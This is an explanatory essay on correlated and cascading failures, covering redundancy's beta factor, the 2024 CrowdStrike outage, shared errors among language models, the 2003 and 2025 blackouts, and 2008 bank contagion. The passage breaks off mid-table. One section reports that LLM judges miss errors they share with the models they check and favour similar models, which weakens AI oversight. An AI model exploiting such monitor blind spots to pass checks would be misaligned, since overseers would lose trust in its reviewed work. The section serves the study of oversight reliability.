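Once a system has two units, almost the only way to make it safer is to reduce β, for example by buying the units from different suppliers or putting them in different buildings.

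Even a small β makes joint failure far more likely. One of Knight and Leveson's programs picked at random failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and two picked at random both failed on about 13. A program therefore shared roughly 2% of its failures with any given other program, compared with 0.05% if they had failed independently. Someone looking at the faults of two programs could easily miss an overlap of 2%.

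The method reduces all common causes to one number, and Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single coefficient could describe failures whose likelihood varies from input to input. The number is also hard to measure for very reliable systems. American aviation rules allow a critical system on an airliner about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at that level, so an engineer who claims such reliability for redundant software is relying on judgement about β.

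### One update and 8.5 million computers

Identical copies of a program that receive the same input have a β of 100% for any fault that input triggers. For example, on 19 July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software that watches computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where an error can stop the whole machine, and computers around the world crashed.

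Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. The disruption was much wider than this share suggests because many businesses that use CrowdStrike run critical services.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between its detection rules and the code on customers' machines. In February 2024 the company had added a feature that let its engineers write rules with 21 fields, each matching one piece of information about activity on the computer, but the code supplied only 20 pieces. This did no harm for months because every rule had a wildcard in the last field, which accepted any value. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value there. Falcon tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, and Windows crashed.

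CrowdStrike had several chances to catch the error. It ran automated tests during development and a stress test in March, and then released four rules without trouble. But all of these used a wildcard in the 21st field, so none could expose the fault. The program that checked new rules before release assumed that customers' machines supplied all 21 values. These seemingly separate checks all missed the same fault, much like versions of a program that fail on the same inputs.

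The company released new versions of the Falcon program itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, but these protections did not apply to detection rules, which went to every connected machine at once. Customers who had stayed behind were safe only if their version predated the February feature. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Windows machines that were offline during that time were unaffected, as were all Macs and Linux computers. By 29 July about 99% of the Windows machines were connected to CrowdStrike again.

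The affected customers were separate organisations, and one customer's crash did not cause another's. Being separate gave them little protection because they all relied on the same component, which one supplier could change everywhere within minutes. This dependence is often called a monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants.

CrowdStrike responded by adding the missing checks, giving customers more control over rule updates, and releasing new rules in stages. A small group of machines now receives each rule first, and the rest receive it only if nothing goes wrong. The copies therefore differ for a while, and a fault can appear before most machines have it. If the first group had been 1% of the machines that crashed, the July update would have stopped about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Staging also delays rules meant to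 catch new kinds of attack, and it misses any fault that stays hidden until after the last group has the update, as the two-digit year problem did.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies may share weaknesses, because developers train them on much of the same public text and use similar designs. A system that combines several of them may therefore still be a monoculture, though researchers often assume otherwise when they ask one model to check another's work.

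*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistake. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, it takes the questions both got wrong and counts how often they chose the same wrong answer. Leaving out the correct answers matters because two good models agree on those anyway.

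When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although neither company had published any connection between them.

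The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models, or people, would agree more often than random guessers. This is Eckhardt and Lee's effect again, and it still makes using several models a weaker safeguard. A majority vote can be correct when two models give different wrong answers, if enough others are right, but when two give the same wrong answer, their votes add together.

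Models agreed more on their mistakes when they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture, or were more accurate. On Helm, the statistical model fitted by Kim and colleagues predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will share 60% of their wrong answers, rising to about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. On the Hugging Face data, common origins and accuracy had effects of similar size.

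Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on about 81% of questions, so raw agreement reveals little. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

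Two models have a CAPA score of 0 if they agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 if they always agree. For example, two 90% accurate models answering yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91% of the time, they score 0.5. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a narrow preference for an answer counts for less than a confident one.

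Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The cause is still unclear. Similarity rose only slightly with the difficulty of the question, so little of the trend is explained by better models failing only on questions that are hard for every model. Training models to follow instructions seemed to strengthen the trend.

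*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* had analysed a related problem in software engineering, where debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Whether it does depends on which faults the testing removes.

Using one model to check another works less well when the two make similar mistakes. A judge model without an answer key will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that all nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a larger Meta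 model. On multiple-choice questions with known answers, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Meta model 51%.

Shared errors can also affect people whom many separate organisations assess. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each used a language model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had ranked the applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of this gap is harmless, because some applicants suited the job better and a good ranking should put them first. The rest comes from errors the models share, which make an applicant whom one model wrongly ranks low more likely to be wrongly ranked low by others.

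In both studies the models answered without exchanging messages, so their agreement did not come from persuading one another. Persuasion is a different way for a group of agents to go wrong. The studies are limited because most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, while people mainly use these models to write text or code and to carry out tasks. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

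In June 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus partly filled both gaps by repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents from five companies in place of students. According to The Shape of Code, the agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 passed the acceptance test. The researchers ran these 48 on a million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more of the Pascal programs would have been expected to fail together on six inputs, but they did so on 426. The Rust programs failed together on 424 inputs where six were expected, and the Python programs on 424 where 57 were expected.

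The agents' programs failed less often than the students' had, though later studies with people also found lower error rates than Knight and Leveson's. The students' programs had failed together about ten times as often as chance would predict. The agents' programs exceeded chance by more than that in Pascal and Rust, and by slightly less in Python. The nearly equal counts in the three languages suggest that much the same inputs caused failures in each. The experiment covered only one small problem, whose specification has circulated for decades and may have been in the agents' training data.

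When one model checks another, the overlap between their errors matters as well as the checker's accuracy. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes. A strong checker that would have made 60 of the same mistakes can catch at most the other 40. A weaker checker that was trained differently and shares only 30 of the mistakes could catch up to 70, but it would probably also reject more correct answers, which someone would have to review.

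## The blackouts of 2003 in North America and 2025 in Iberia

The students' programs and the language models failed on the same inputs without affecting one another. Parts of a power grid can also fail together because each failure causes the next. A grid's thousands of generators and lines have many owners, but they are electrically connected, so a fault in one place can reach the rest within seconds. Official investigators have reconstructed two such failures in detail, one that began in Ohio in 2003 with overgrown trees and one that began in southern Spain in 2025 with voltage that was too high.

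### How a grid shares its load

Electricity is expensive to store in large quantities, so generators must produce it as customers use it. It is also hard to steer, because it flows along every available path at once, with more of it taking the paths with less resistance. When a line goes out of service, its power moves immediately to the remaining lines, whether or not they can carry it. Baran's simulations left this problem out. Overload spreads in a similar way among computer servers, and losses spread among banks through the debts they owe each other, but in a grid the load moves without anyone deciding to move it.

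Generators in the same grid turn in step, at a frequency of 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. If customers use more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. Large deviations can damage turbines.

Devices called relays protect the equipment. A relay on a transmission line measures the voltage and the current, and divides the voltage by the current. A short circuit, such as a tree touching the line, makes the current jump and the voltage sag, so this ratio falls sharply. The relay then trips the line, which means it opens switches at the end of the line to disconnect it. Many relays also have a slower backup setting, which reacts to short circuits well beyond the end of their own line in case another relay fails to.

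Any part of a grid can fail without warning, so operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N elements to stay within its limits after losing any one of them. Suppose three equal lines bring power to a city and each can safely carry 1,000 megawatts (MW). The city may import at most 2,000 MW, so that if one line trips, the other two can carry 1,000 MW each. The lights stay on, but the grid no longer meets the rule, because a second trip would put 2,000 MW on the last line. The operators must therefore cut the import to 1,000 MW. In 2003 North American operators had 30 minutes for such adjustments, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). In a few areas they planned for the loss of two elements at once, for example where one lightning strike could hit two lines on the same towers.

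If all the lines between two regions trip, each region becomes an electrical island with its own frequency. An island keeps running if its generators can match its demand. If they fall short, the frequency drops and automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers to try to keep the rest supplied. This is called load shedding, and Google recommends the same practice for overloaded servers. Islanding protects everyone outside an unstable region, but it leaves a region that was importing power suddenly short of it.

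### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, the company that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, failed at 14:14. Operators relied on it to learn when a line had tripped. According to the control room's logs, one operator knew of the failure immediately and another found out only at 15:45, although the operators may have written these entries later. Support staff restarted individual computers, but the alarms worked again only after a complete restart early the next morning.

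The regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator, might have noticed the trouble instead, but its computer model of the grid was not giving valid results. Its staff checked a shared database for outages they had missed, but nobody had entered the loss of one line in southern Ohio.

The task force later simulated the grid's condition at 15:05 and found that it still met the N-1 rule. Then one of FirstEnergy's 345,000-volt lines sagged into a tree and tripped, and two more did the same over the next 36 minutes. Lines sag as current heats them, but all three were carrying less than their rated load, so the cause was that the trees had grown too tall. FirstEnergy trimmed them on a five-year cycle, and a trimming crew was working three spans away when one of the lines failed.

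Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and smaller lines began to fail too. The rule required FirstEnergy to restore a safety margin within 30 minutes of the first loss, but its operators did not know they had lost the line. At 16:05:57 a fourth large line, Sammis-Star, tripped. The task force concluded that no one could have prevented the cascade after that. Disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then might have been enough, but the area had no equipment to do this automatically when the voltage fell.

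The Sammis-Star line was carrying a heavy load at low voltage, and its relay disconnected it as it would for a distant short circuit, although the line had not touched a tree. The relay measures the ratio of voltage to current. If current doubles while voltage falls by a tenth, that ratio drops to 45% of its usual value, even with no fault on the line. Relays then disconnected line after line in Ohio and Michigan for the same reason.

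These trips also left operators less time to act when they most needed it, which in Perrow's terms tightened the system's coupling. One overloaded line in Ohio had taken 20 minutes to sag and fail while carrying 160% to 180% of its normal limit. The task force thought that without the relays' backup settings the grid might have stayed stable for another 15 minutes to an hour, long enough for operators to recognise the problem and cut demand. It concluded that the relays greatly widened and sped up the blackout but did not cause it.

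At 16:10:38 the last large line from northern Ohio to the east tripped. The only remaining route to Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit was through Canada, so power surged around Lake Erie through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan rose from about 300 MW to 3,700 MW. Within two seconds, 2,100 MW were flowing from Michigan into Ontario. Generators fell out of step with one another and disconnected to avoid damage.

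By 16:13, seven minutes after the Sammis-Star line failed, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Most of the damage happened in the last three minutes. The blackout covered an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand.

### Why some areas stayed lit

The blackout could have been much larger. The affected area used only about a tenth of the power in the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves the eastern two-thirds of the United States and Canada. It did not affect the western and Texan grids, which connect to the eastern one only through a few small direct-current links. These links do not require generators on both sides to turn in step.

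The task force gave several reasons why the cascade stopped within the eastern grid. Power swings weaken with distance. Areas with many high-voltage lines could absorb the swings, while those with few lines tripped. Operators in New York, New England and the mid-Atlantic states had expected heavy demand and prepared reserves to support the voltage. Some long lines with little support around them tripped early and cut off the unstable region.

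By 16:10:45 the north-east was almost completely separate from the rest of the grid. The rest had about 3,700 MW more generation than it needed but was hardly affected. The north-east had been importing that power and could not match its own supply and demand without it. It broke into several islands, and about 84% of the generating units lost that day tripped after the islands had formed.

A few islands survived. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces balanced supply and demand, and so did part of western New York, with the help of large hydroelectric plants. North-western Ontario stayed connected to Manitoba and Minnesota. Other islands failed even after shedding a great deal of load, partly because nobody had coordinated the generators' protection with the load shedding. Some generators disconnected when conditions did not justify it, which cut supply while load shedding was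 reducing demand to match it.

The grid split where its lines were electrically weakest, not where operators chose. The task force concluded that equipment for splitting the grid at chosen places would not have stopped the cascade that day. Most of the grid kept running, but the part that separated from it failed almost completely.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Transmission lines in Ohio carried too much power in 2003, while many in Spain carried too little in 2025. Janusz Bialek, an engineer at Imperial College London, gives the background in his slides for a talk, *Iberian blackout* (2026). Equipment on an alternating-current grid continually takes up energy and returns it, an exchange called reactive power. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A transmission line absorbs reactive power when heavily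 loaded and produces it when lightly loaded.

Conventional power plants can smoothly adjust their reactive power to keep the voltage steady. On 28 April 2025, wind and solar supplied about 70% of Spain's generation, and only ten conventional plants were doing this, few of them in the south. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that this was the lowest number so far that year.

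In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. The first swings started at 12:03, and Bialek attributes them to faulty controls at a solar plant. The second were a familiar slow swing between Iberia and eastern Europe. Operators calmed both by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, which spread less power over more lines and so raised the voltage. By 12:32 the swings were over and the voltage on the main grid was within its normal limits.

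ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, describes the sequence that followed in its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* also gives the sequence in its summary of the panel's 472-page report.

| Time | Event | Power lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
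| Same period | Net demand on local networks rises | about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, with the plants behind it | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces trip | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | |
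| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France disconnects | |

Large renewable plants had also cut their output by about 500 MW in the first minute. Spanish rules required most wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they produced, whatever the voltage. A plant that reduced its output or tripped therefore absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. Some lines also carried less power as a result, which raised the voltage further, and the higher voltage caused more plants to trip.

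The losses eventually left Iberia short of power, and the frequency fell. Automatic load shedding started as designed, but it made the voltage problem worse because disconnected customers no longer absorbed reactive power and the lines that had served them carried even less power. The direct-current line continued to export power to France because its controls were set to hold the flow constant. The collapse took under 90 seconds, and the last link was lost 27 seconds after the first large trip, near Granada.

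Outside Spain and Portugal, only a small area of southern France lost power, and only briefly. Protective devices disconnected the lines at the border and stopped the loss of synchronism from spreading further into Europe, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. As in 2003, separating the grid kept power on in the larger part but not in the smaller one.

### Sensible settings that worked badly together

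Most of the arrangements made sense individually. Excessive voltage can break down insulation, so a plant should disconnect before it is damaged. A fixed proportion of reactive power was simple to specify and presumably did little harm while conventional plants could correct the voltage. Load shedding is the right response to a shortage of generation, which is what engineers designed it for.

The rules for Spain's grid and its power plants interacted badly. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435,000 volts in some circumstances, while most of Europe stopped at 420,000. Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435,000 or 440,000 volts, depending on their age, so the grid could legally run at a voltage at which some plants were allowed to disconnect. Many plants also followed the same rule for reactive power, which meant that their disconnections all pushed the voltage up. The failure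 combined a common cause with a cascade, because the plants shared a weakness and each disconnection brought the next plant closer to its limit.

Some parts of the grid performed badly even when judged individually. According to Power Magazine, the panel found that some plants disconnected at voltages they were required to tolerate, and others disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a spike pass. Several conventional generators did not supply the required reactive power for as much of the time as the rules demanded, and they faced no financial penalty. Bialek notes that the voltage on the main grid was still below 435,000 volts when the Granada transformer tripped.

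The operators also had equipment that might have helped. Spain's reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, were only about 58% in use at 12:32. Staff had disconnected some of them during the oscillations, when the voltage briefly dropped, and had to reconnect them by hand. The panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

The panel concluded that Iberia would have fallen out of sync with the European grid even with much higher inertia, as UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in speed. Solar panels have none, and a shortage of it was another popular explanation for the blackout. Portugal's experience supports the panel's view that voltage control was the main weakness. Portugal requires its wind and solar plants to help control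 the voltage, and according to Bialek it had no voltage problem of its own until Spain pulled the Portuguese grid down.

Responsibility for the Iberian blackout remains in dispute. EPRI, an American research institute, stresses weak voltage control and the more than 100 manual switching actions that operators took that morning, in a review paid for by Iberdrola and Endesa, two of Spain's large power companies. In April 2026 Spain's energy regulator opened proceedings against both the grid operator and power companies.

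Perrow placed power grids among the tightly coupled systems whose interactions are linear and easy to foresee. The Ohio cascade mostly fits that description, since engineers know that losing a line shifts its load onto neighbouring lines. In Iberia, however, a remedy for one problem created the conditions for another, and load shedding, the last defence, then made the second problem worse. It was the first blackout of its kind on the European grid. A grid like Spain's probably now belongs among Perrow's complex systems, though its operators still run it under rules for a simpler system.

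### Generation that nobody could see

Hundreds of thousands of small generators added to the complexity. Grid operators do not monitor or control most units below 1 MW, such as solar panels on houses. They can measure how much power flows from the main grid into each local network, but this flow rises in the same way when solar panels switch off as when people turn on more appliances.

In the minute before the Granada transformer tripped, the flow of power to Spain's local networks rose by about 317 MW. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the panel could not say in its first report how much of this came from rooftop solar disconnecting and how much from higher demand. Higher voltage can make some appliances use more power. Data from two makers of the electronics that connect solar panels to the grid later showed that rooftop systems tended to trip when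 the voltage on the main grid rose. Bialek says the causes of many other trips are still unknown for lack of data.

Each solar panel was too small to matter alone, and each owner had good reason to want it to switch off at high voltage. Together the panels acted like one sizeable power station that might disconnect at any moment and that operators couldn't see on their screens. The N-1 rule requires operators to plan for the loss of their largest element, but it doesn't count a group of panels with similar settings as an element.

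Local load shedding can also worsen a power shortage, because on a sunny day the neighbourhood it disconnects may be supplying more power than it uses. The panel recommended equipment that checks the direction of the power flow before disconnecting customers. It also recommended that new small solar systems be able to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage.

The European incident scale also did not register the voltage rise that caused the blackout. Spain's voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, and the scale counts only periods longer than 30 seconds as violations, according to the part of the final report that gruizlegal (2026) reproduces in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)*.

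### Getting the power back

Most power stations need electricity to start, so after a blackout operators begin with a few that can start without it, usually hydroelectric or gas plants, in a process called a black start. They build small separate grids, or islands, around these plants, adding generators and customers in small steps so that supply matches demand, and then join the islands. Operators can also bring in power from a neighbouring grid that is still working.

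Operators in Spain and Portugal drew power from France and Morocco while also trying to build islands from plants inside their own countries. Several of these islands failed, including those in Galicia and Andalucía, and operators had to restore those regions from neighbouring ones. Solar plants that nobody could control made the small islands difficult to balance. Telephone systems at local network companies and generators also went down. Spain had restored half of its demand by 22:00 and almost all of it by 7:00 the next morning, according to NESO, Great Britain's grid operator. Restoration took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

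In 2003 some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The comparison is not quite fair to the 2003 operators, who had to restore about twice as much demand and had lost 19 nuclear units, which can take days to return to full power. Operators in both blackouts had neighbouring grids that were still working, which greatly helps a black start. Spain could not have drawn power from France if all of Europe had gone dark in 2025.

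Relays helped spread the failure, but they also helped the grid recover. They disconnected generators and lines early enough to protect the equipment from damage, so operators could use it again within hours or days. A relay setting that keeps a generator connected for longer may prevent a blackout, but if the blackout happens anyway, damaged generators could make it last for months while manufacturers build replacements. Engineers comparing relay settings have to weigh the size of a failure against its duration.

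### How rare the largest blackouts are

Each investigation traced a particular event, and neither shows how often to expect such blackouts. Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and colleagues examined 427 blackouts in North America between 1984 and 1998. In *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2007), Dobson, Carreras and colleagues describe the sizes as roughly following a power law, in which the probability density of a blackout of size S is proportional to S^−α. Their estimates of α for North America range from about 1.3 to 2.

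If α is 2, doubling the size halves the chance that a blackout will exceed it, so about one in 62 blackouts of at least 1,000 MW would be larger than that of 2003. If the excess over 1,000 MW instead followed an exponential distribution with an average of 1,000 MW, each further 1,000 MW would cut the chance by nearly two-thirds, and fewer than one in 10²⁶ of these blackouts would be as large as that of 2003. Statisticians call the power law heavy-tailed. Because a grid is finite, the power law must fail at some size, but it can hold over a range that includes disasters.

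With a heavy tail, rare large blackouts can also cause as much total harm as common smaller ones, or more. When α is 2, blackouts between 20,000 and 40,000 MW occur a twentieth as often as those between 1,000 and 2,000 MW but are twenty times larger, so the two groups cause the same total loss over time. If α is below 2, the larger blackouts cause more. By contrast, the ten independent parts in the first section would almost never all fail in the same year.

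Cascades can produce such a tail in a simple model where each failure causes λ further failures on average. The expected total from one initial failure is 1/(1 − λ), which is 2 when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. As λ approaches 1, the distribution of sizes approaches a power law with α equal to 1.5, within the observed range. An engineer who saw only typical days might not notice that λ had risen from 0.5 to 0.9, because most initial failures would still cause few others.

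Dobson, Carreras and colleagues think that economic pressure pushes grids towards this critical point. The safety margin shrinks as demand grows and utilities try to use their equipment fully, and each blackout prompts upgrades that restore some of it. In their simulations, measures that prevented small blackouts could make large ones more frequent, because the grid then ran closer to its limits.

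City sizes, which also follow a power law, could explain the same data. *Emergence of Scale-Free Blackout Sizes in Power Grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) derives a heavy tail from them, because cutting off a very large city causes a very large blackout. On this account, even a grid far from its critical point would have a heavy tail. Extra margin should thin the tail if Dobson and colleagues are right, but would do less if city sizes explain it.

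### Connections between networks

Grids also depend on other networks. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010) uses the Italian blackout of September 2003 as an example. According to the paper, power failures disabled communications equipment, and the loss of communications caused further power failures.

Their model has two networks with the same number of nodes, and every node depends on a partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected group in its own network. The researchers removed some nodes at random from one network. Their partners in the second network failed, which broke up that network and cut off more nodes. The partners of those nodes then failed in the first network, and the process continued until no more nodes failed.

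Let p be the share of nodes left after the initial removal, k the average number of links per node, and P the share that still works at the end. For randomly linked networks,

P = p(1 − e^(−kP)) for a single network

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))² for two networks that depend on each other

With an average of four links per node, a single network shrinks smoothly as nodes are removed and breaks up completely only after 75% of them have gone. The pair collapses after about 39% have gone. Baran's mesh also deteriorated rapidly beyond a certain level of attack, but the pair fails in a single jump. An operator watching the share of working nodes would see about 31% still running just before the collapse and almost none just after it.

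Linking two networks can also protect them. *Suppressing Cascades of Load in Interdependent Networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2012) models load as grains of sand that land on random nodes. A node that reaches its capacity passes one grain to each of its neighbours, which may then do the same. The paper joins two such networks and varies the proportion of nodes linked to the other network. As that proportion rose, the largest cascades within each network became rarer, then more common again. In one example, they were rarest when about 7.5% of nodes had such a link.

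A few links between two networks let an overloaded one pass some of its load to the other. Many links also let cascades spread from one to the other, and because each link adds capacity, the two together can hold more load and so have larger cascades. Brummitt and colleagues found that the best number of links differs for networks with different capacities, so two owners may not agree on how many to build.

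Engineers object that such models leave out the physics of power. *Do Topological Models Provide Good Information About Electricity Infrastructure Vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) compared models based only on a network's connections with a simulation of power flows. The simpler models reproduced some general trends but could mislead about which failures were dangerous. Both blackouts support the objection. In the sandpile, load moves from a node to its neighbours, but in 2003 it moved in about a second to lines on the far side of Lake Erie. A node in the sandpile topples only when overloaded, whereas in Iberia the lines had too little load, and removing more made the problem worse.

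Buldyrev's model also makes power and communications depend on each other more strictly than they do in a real grid. FirstEnergy's lines kept working when its alarms failed, and the first large line to trip, about 50 minutes later, tripped because of a tree. Korkali and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, simulated power grids whose operators could use a communications network to control a cascade. In all but the most extreme cases, more links between the two networks made the grid less vulnerable, the opposite of what the abstract model predicts. Communications let operators act before a cascade grows. FirstEnergy's operators could have done so in the hour before Sammis-Star tripped if they had known which lines they had lost.

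## Financial contagion in the crisis of 2008

Financial trouble spreads between banks more slowly than load shifts between power lines, because it spreads through contracts and the decisions of lenders and investors. In September 2008 the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, a large and well-connected American investment bank, started a panic that governments contained by lending and guaranteeing very large sums.

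### How trouble spreads from bank to bank

A bank's capital is its assets (what it owns and what others owe it) minus its debts. A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 90 has capital of 10, so it can lose 10 and still pay everyone in full. If it loses 25, its creditors lose the other 15. Some of those creditors may be banks too, and any bank whose share of the loss exceeds its own capital will also fail.

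One bank can harm another even when neither owes the other anything. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 10, and half of its assets are securities that many other banks hold. Another bank gets into trouble and sells its holding quickly, which lowers the price by 10%. Accounting rules require banks to value many assets at their current price (marking to market), so the first bank records a loss of 5, half its capital. To bring its capital back to a tenth of its assets, it has to shrink from 95 to 50. Selling 45 of assets under this pressure, which economists call a fire sale, pushes the price down further and hurts every other holder.

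Banks also depend on their lenders to renew short-term loans, because they lend for years but borrow for days or months. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Glasserman and Young, 2015), a survey of research, gives an example with invented figures. A bank has raised 260, lent out 250 and kept 10 in cash. Households then withdraw 120. The bank cuts its loans to two other banks from 100 each to 56 each, and its lending outside the banking system from 50 to 28. The other banks cut their own lending in turn, and the cuts eventually reach a bank that has been lending to the first one, so the first bank loses more than the original 120 in funding.

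Each bank in this chain is protecting itself. In *Rethinking the financial network* (2009), Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, compared this to how people behave in an epidemic. He explained that people who stay at home help to contain the disease, whereas banks that hold on to their cash help to spread the crisis, because other banks need the loans.

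### Lehman, AIG and the money market funds

Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and its creditors lost money directly. One creditor was the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund. Such funds pool savings and lend them to companies and banks for short periods. Savers treat them almost like bank accounts because a share is supposed to be worth exactly one dollar. Lehman's debt made up little more than 1% of the fund's holdings, but the loss pushed the value of a share below a dollar.

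After this fund's loss, savers rushed to withdraw their money from it and then from other funds, including some that held no Lehman debt. The funds had been a major source of short-term loans, which now became scarce for both banks and ordinary companies. By the end of the week the US Treasury had guaranteed the funds' assets to get this lending going again. According to Glasserman and Young, the funds might otherwise have been forced into a fire sale of assets that were hard to sell, and the falling prices would have reduced the value of similar assets elsewhere.

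The insurer AIG got into trouble in a different way. One of its units had sold large banks credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller receives a fee and agrees to cover the buyer's losses if certain debts go unpaid. Many of those debts were subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. In most cases the losses never reached the level at which AIG had to pay. But as the mortgages lost market value, the contracts entitled the banks to demand collateral, meaning cash or securities that they could keep if AIG failed to pay, and AIG could not find enough.

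On 16 September the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. Public money allowed AIG to pay the banks, sparing them losses they might have passed on. The official US inquiry into the crisis concluded that AIG's collapse could have brought down the firms it had dealt with and caused further failures across the financial system. This conclusion can't be tested, because the rescue prevented the collapse.

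Officials had to make these decisions without knowing who owed what to whom. Haldane reports that traders believed Lehman was a party to about $5 trillion of credit default swaps. Many of these contracts offset one another, and the net payouts came to only about $5 billion, but firms could not have known this in September. To judge whether a trading partner was safe, a bank had to know about the partner's own partners, and about theirs, and the number of unknown contracts grew at each step. Lenders who could not see a bank's exposures withdrew their money as a precaution, and this harmed banks that might otherwise have been sound. Spain's grid operators could not see the rooftop solar panels either, but an operator's inability to see a panel does not cause it to disconnect.

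By Haldane's count, public support for the financial system during the crisis had exceeded £5 trillion in loans, new capital and guarantees by April 2009. Losses would probably have been much larger without this support, so the recorded damage understates how badly the system could fail.

### Four banks and two sizes of loss

A small example shows why debts between banks can both protect and endanger them. Four banks each have capital of 10. Each owes the other banks 100 in total, and the others owe it 100. Each also owes money to outside creditors, such as depositors, who have first claim on its remaining assets if it fails. Only the pattern of debts between the banks varies. In a ring, each bank owes its whole 100 to the next bank. In a fully linked network, each bank owes a third of its 100 to each of the other three. In two separate pairs, each bank owes 100 to its partner and nothing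 to the other pair.

Now one bank loses 28. Its capital covers 10, and the remaining 18 falls on the banks to which it owes money.

- In the ring, the next bank loses 18. It can cover 10, so it fails too and passes on 8. The third bank covers this and survives.
- In the fully linked network, the three other banks lose 6 each, and all of them survive.
- In the pairs, the partner loses 18 and fails, and it then falls 8 short on its own debt to the first bank. The first bank has no capital left, so the shortfall goes back and forth until the outside creditors of the first bank have lost 8.

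If the loss is 46, the first bank passes on 36. In the ring, the second bank passes on 26, the third passes on 16, and the fourth passes 6 back to the first, whose outside creditors bear that loss. In the fully linked network, each of the other three banks loses 12, which is more than its capital, so all four fail. In the pairs, two banks fail and the other two lose nothing, but the outside creditors lose 26.

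| Pattern of debts | Failures after a loss of 28 | Outside creditors lose | Failures after a loss of 46 | Outside creditors lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Fully linked | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
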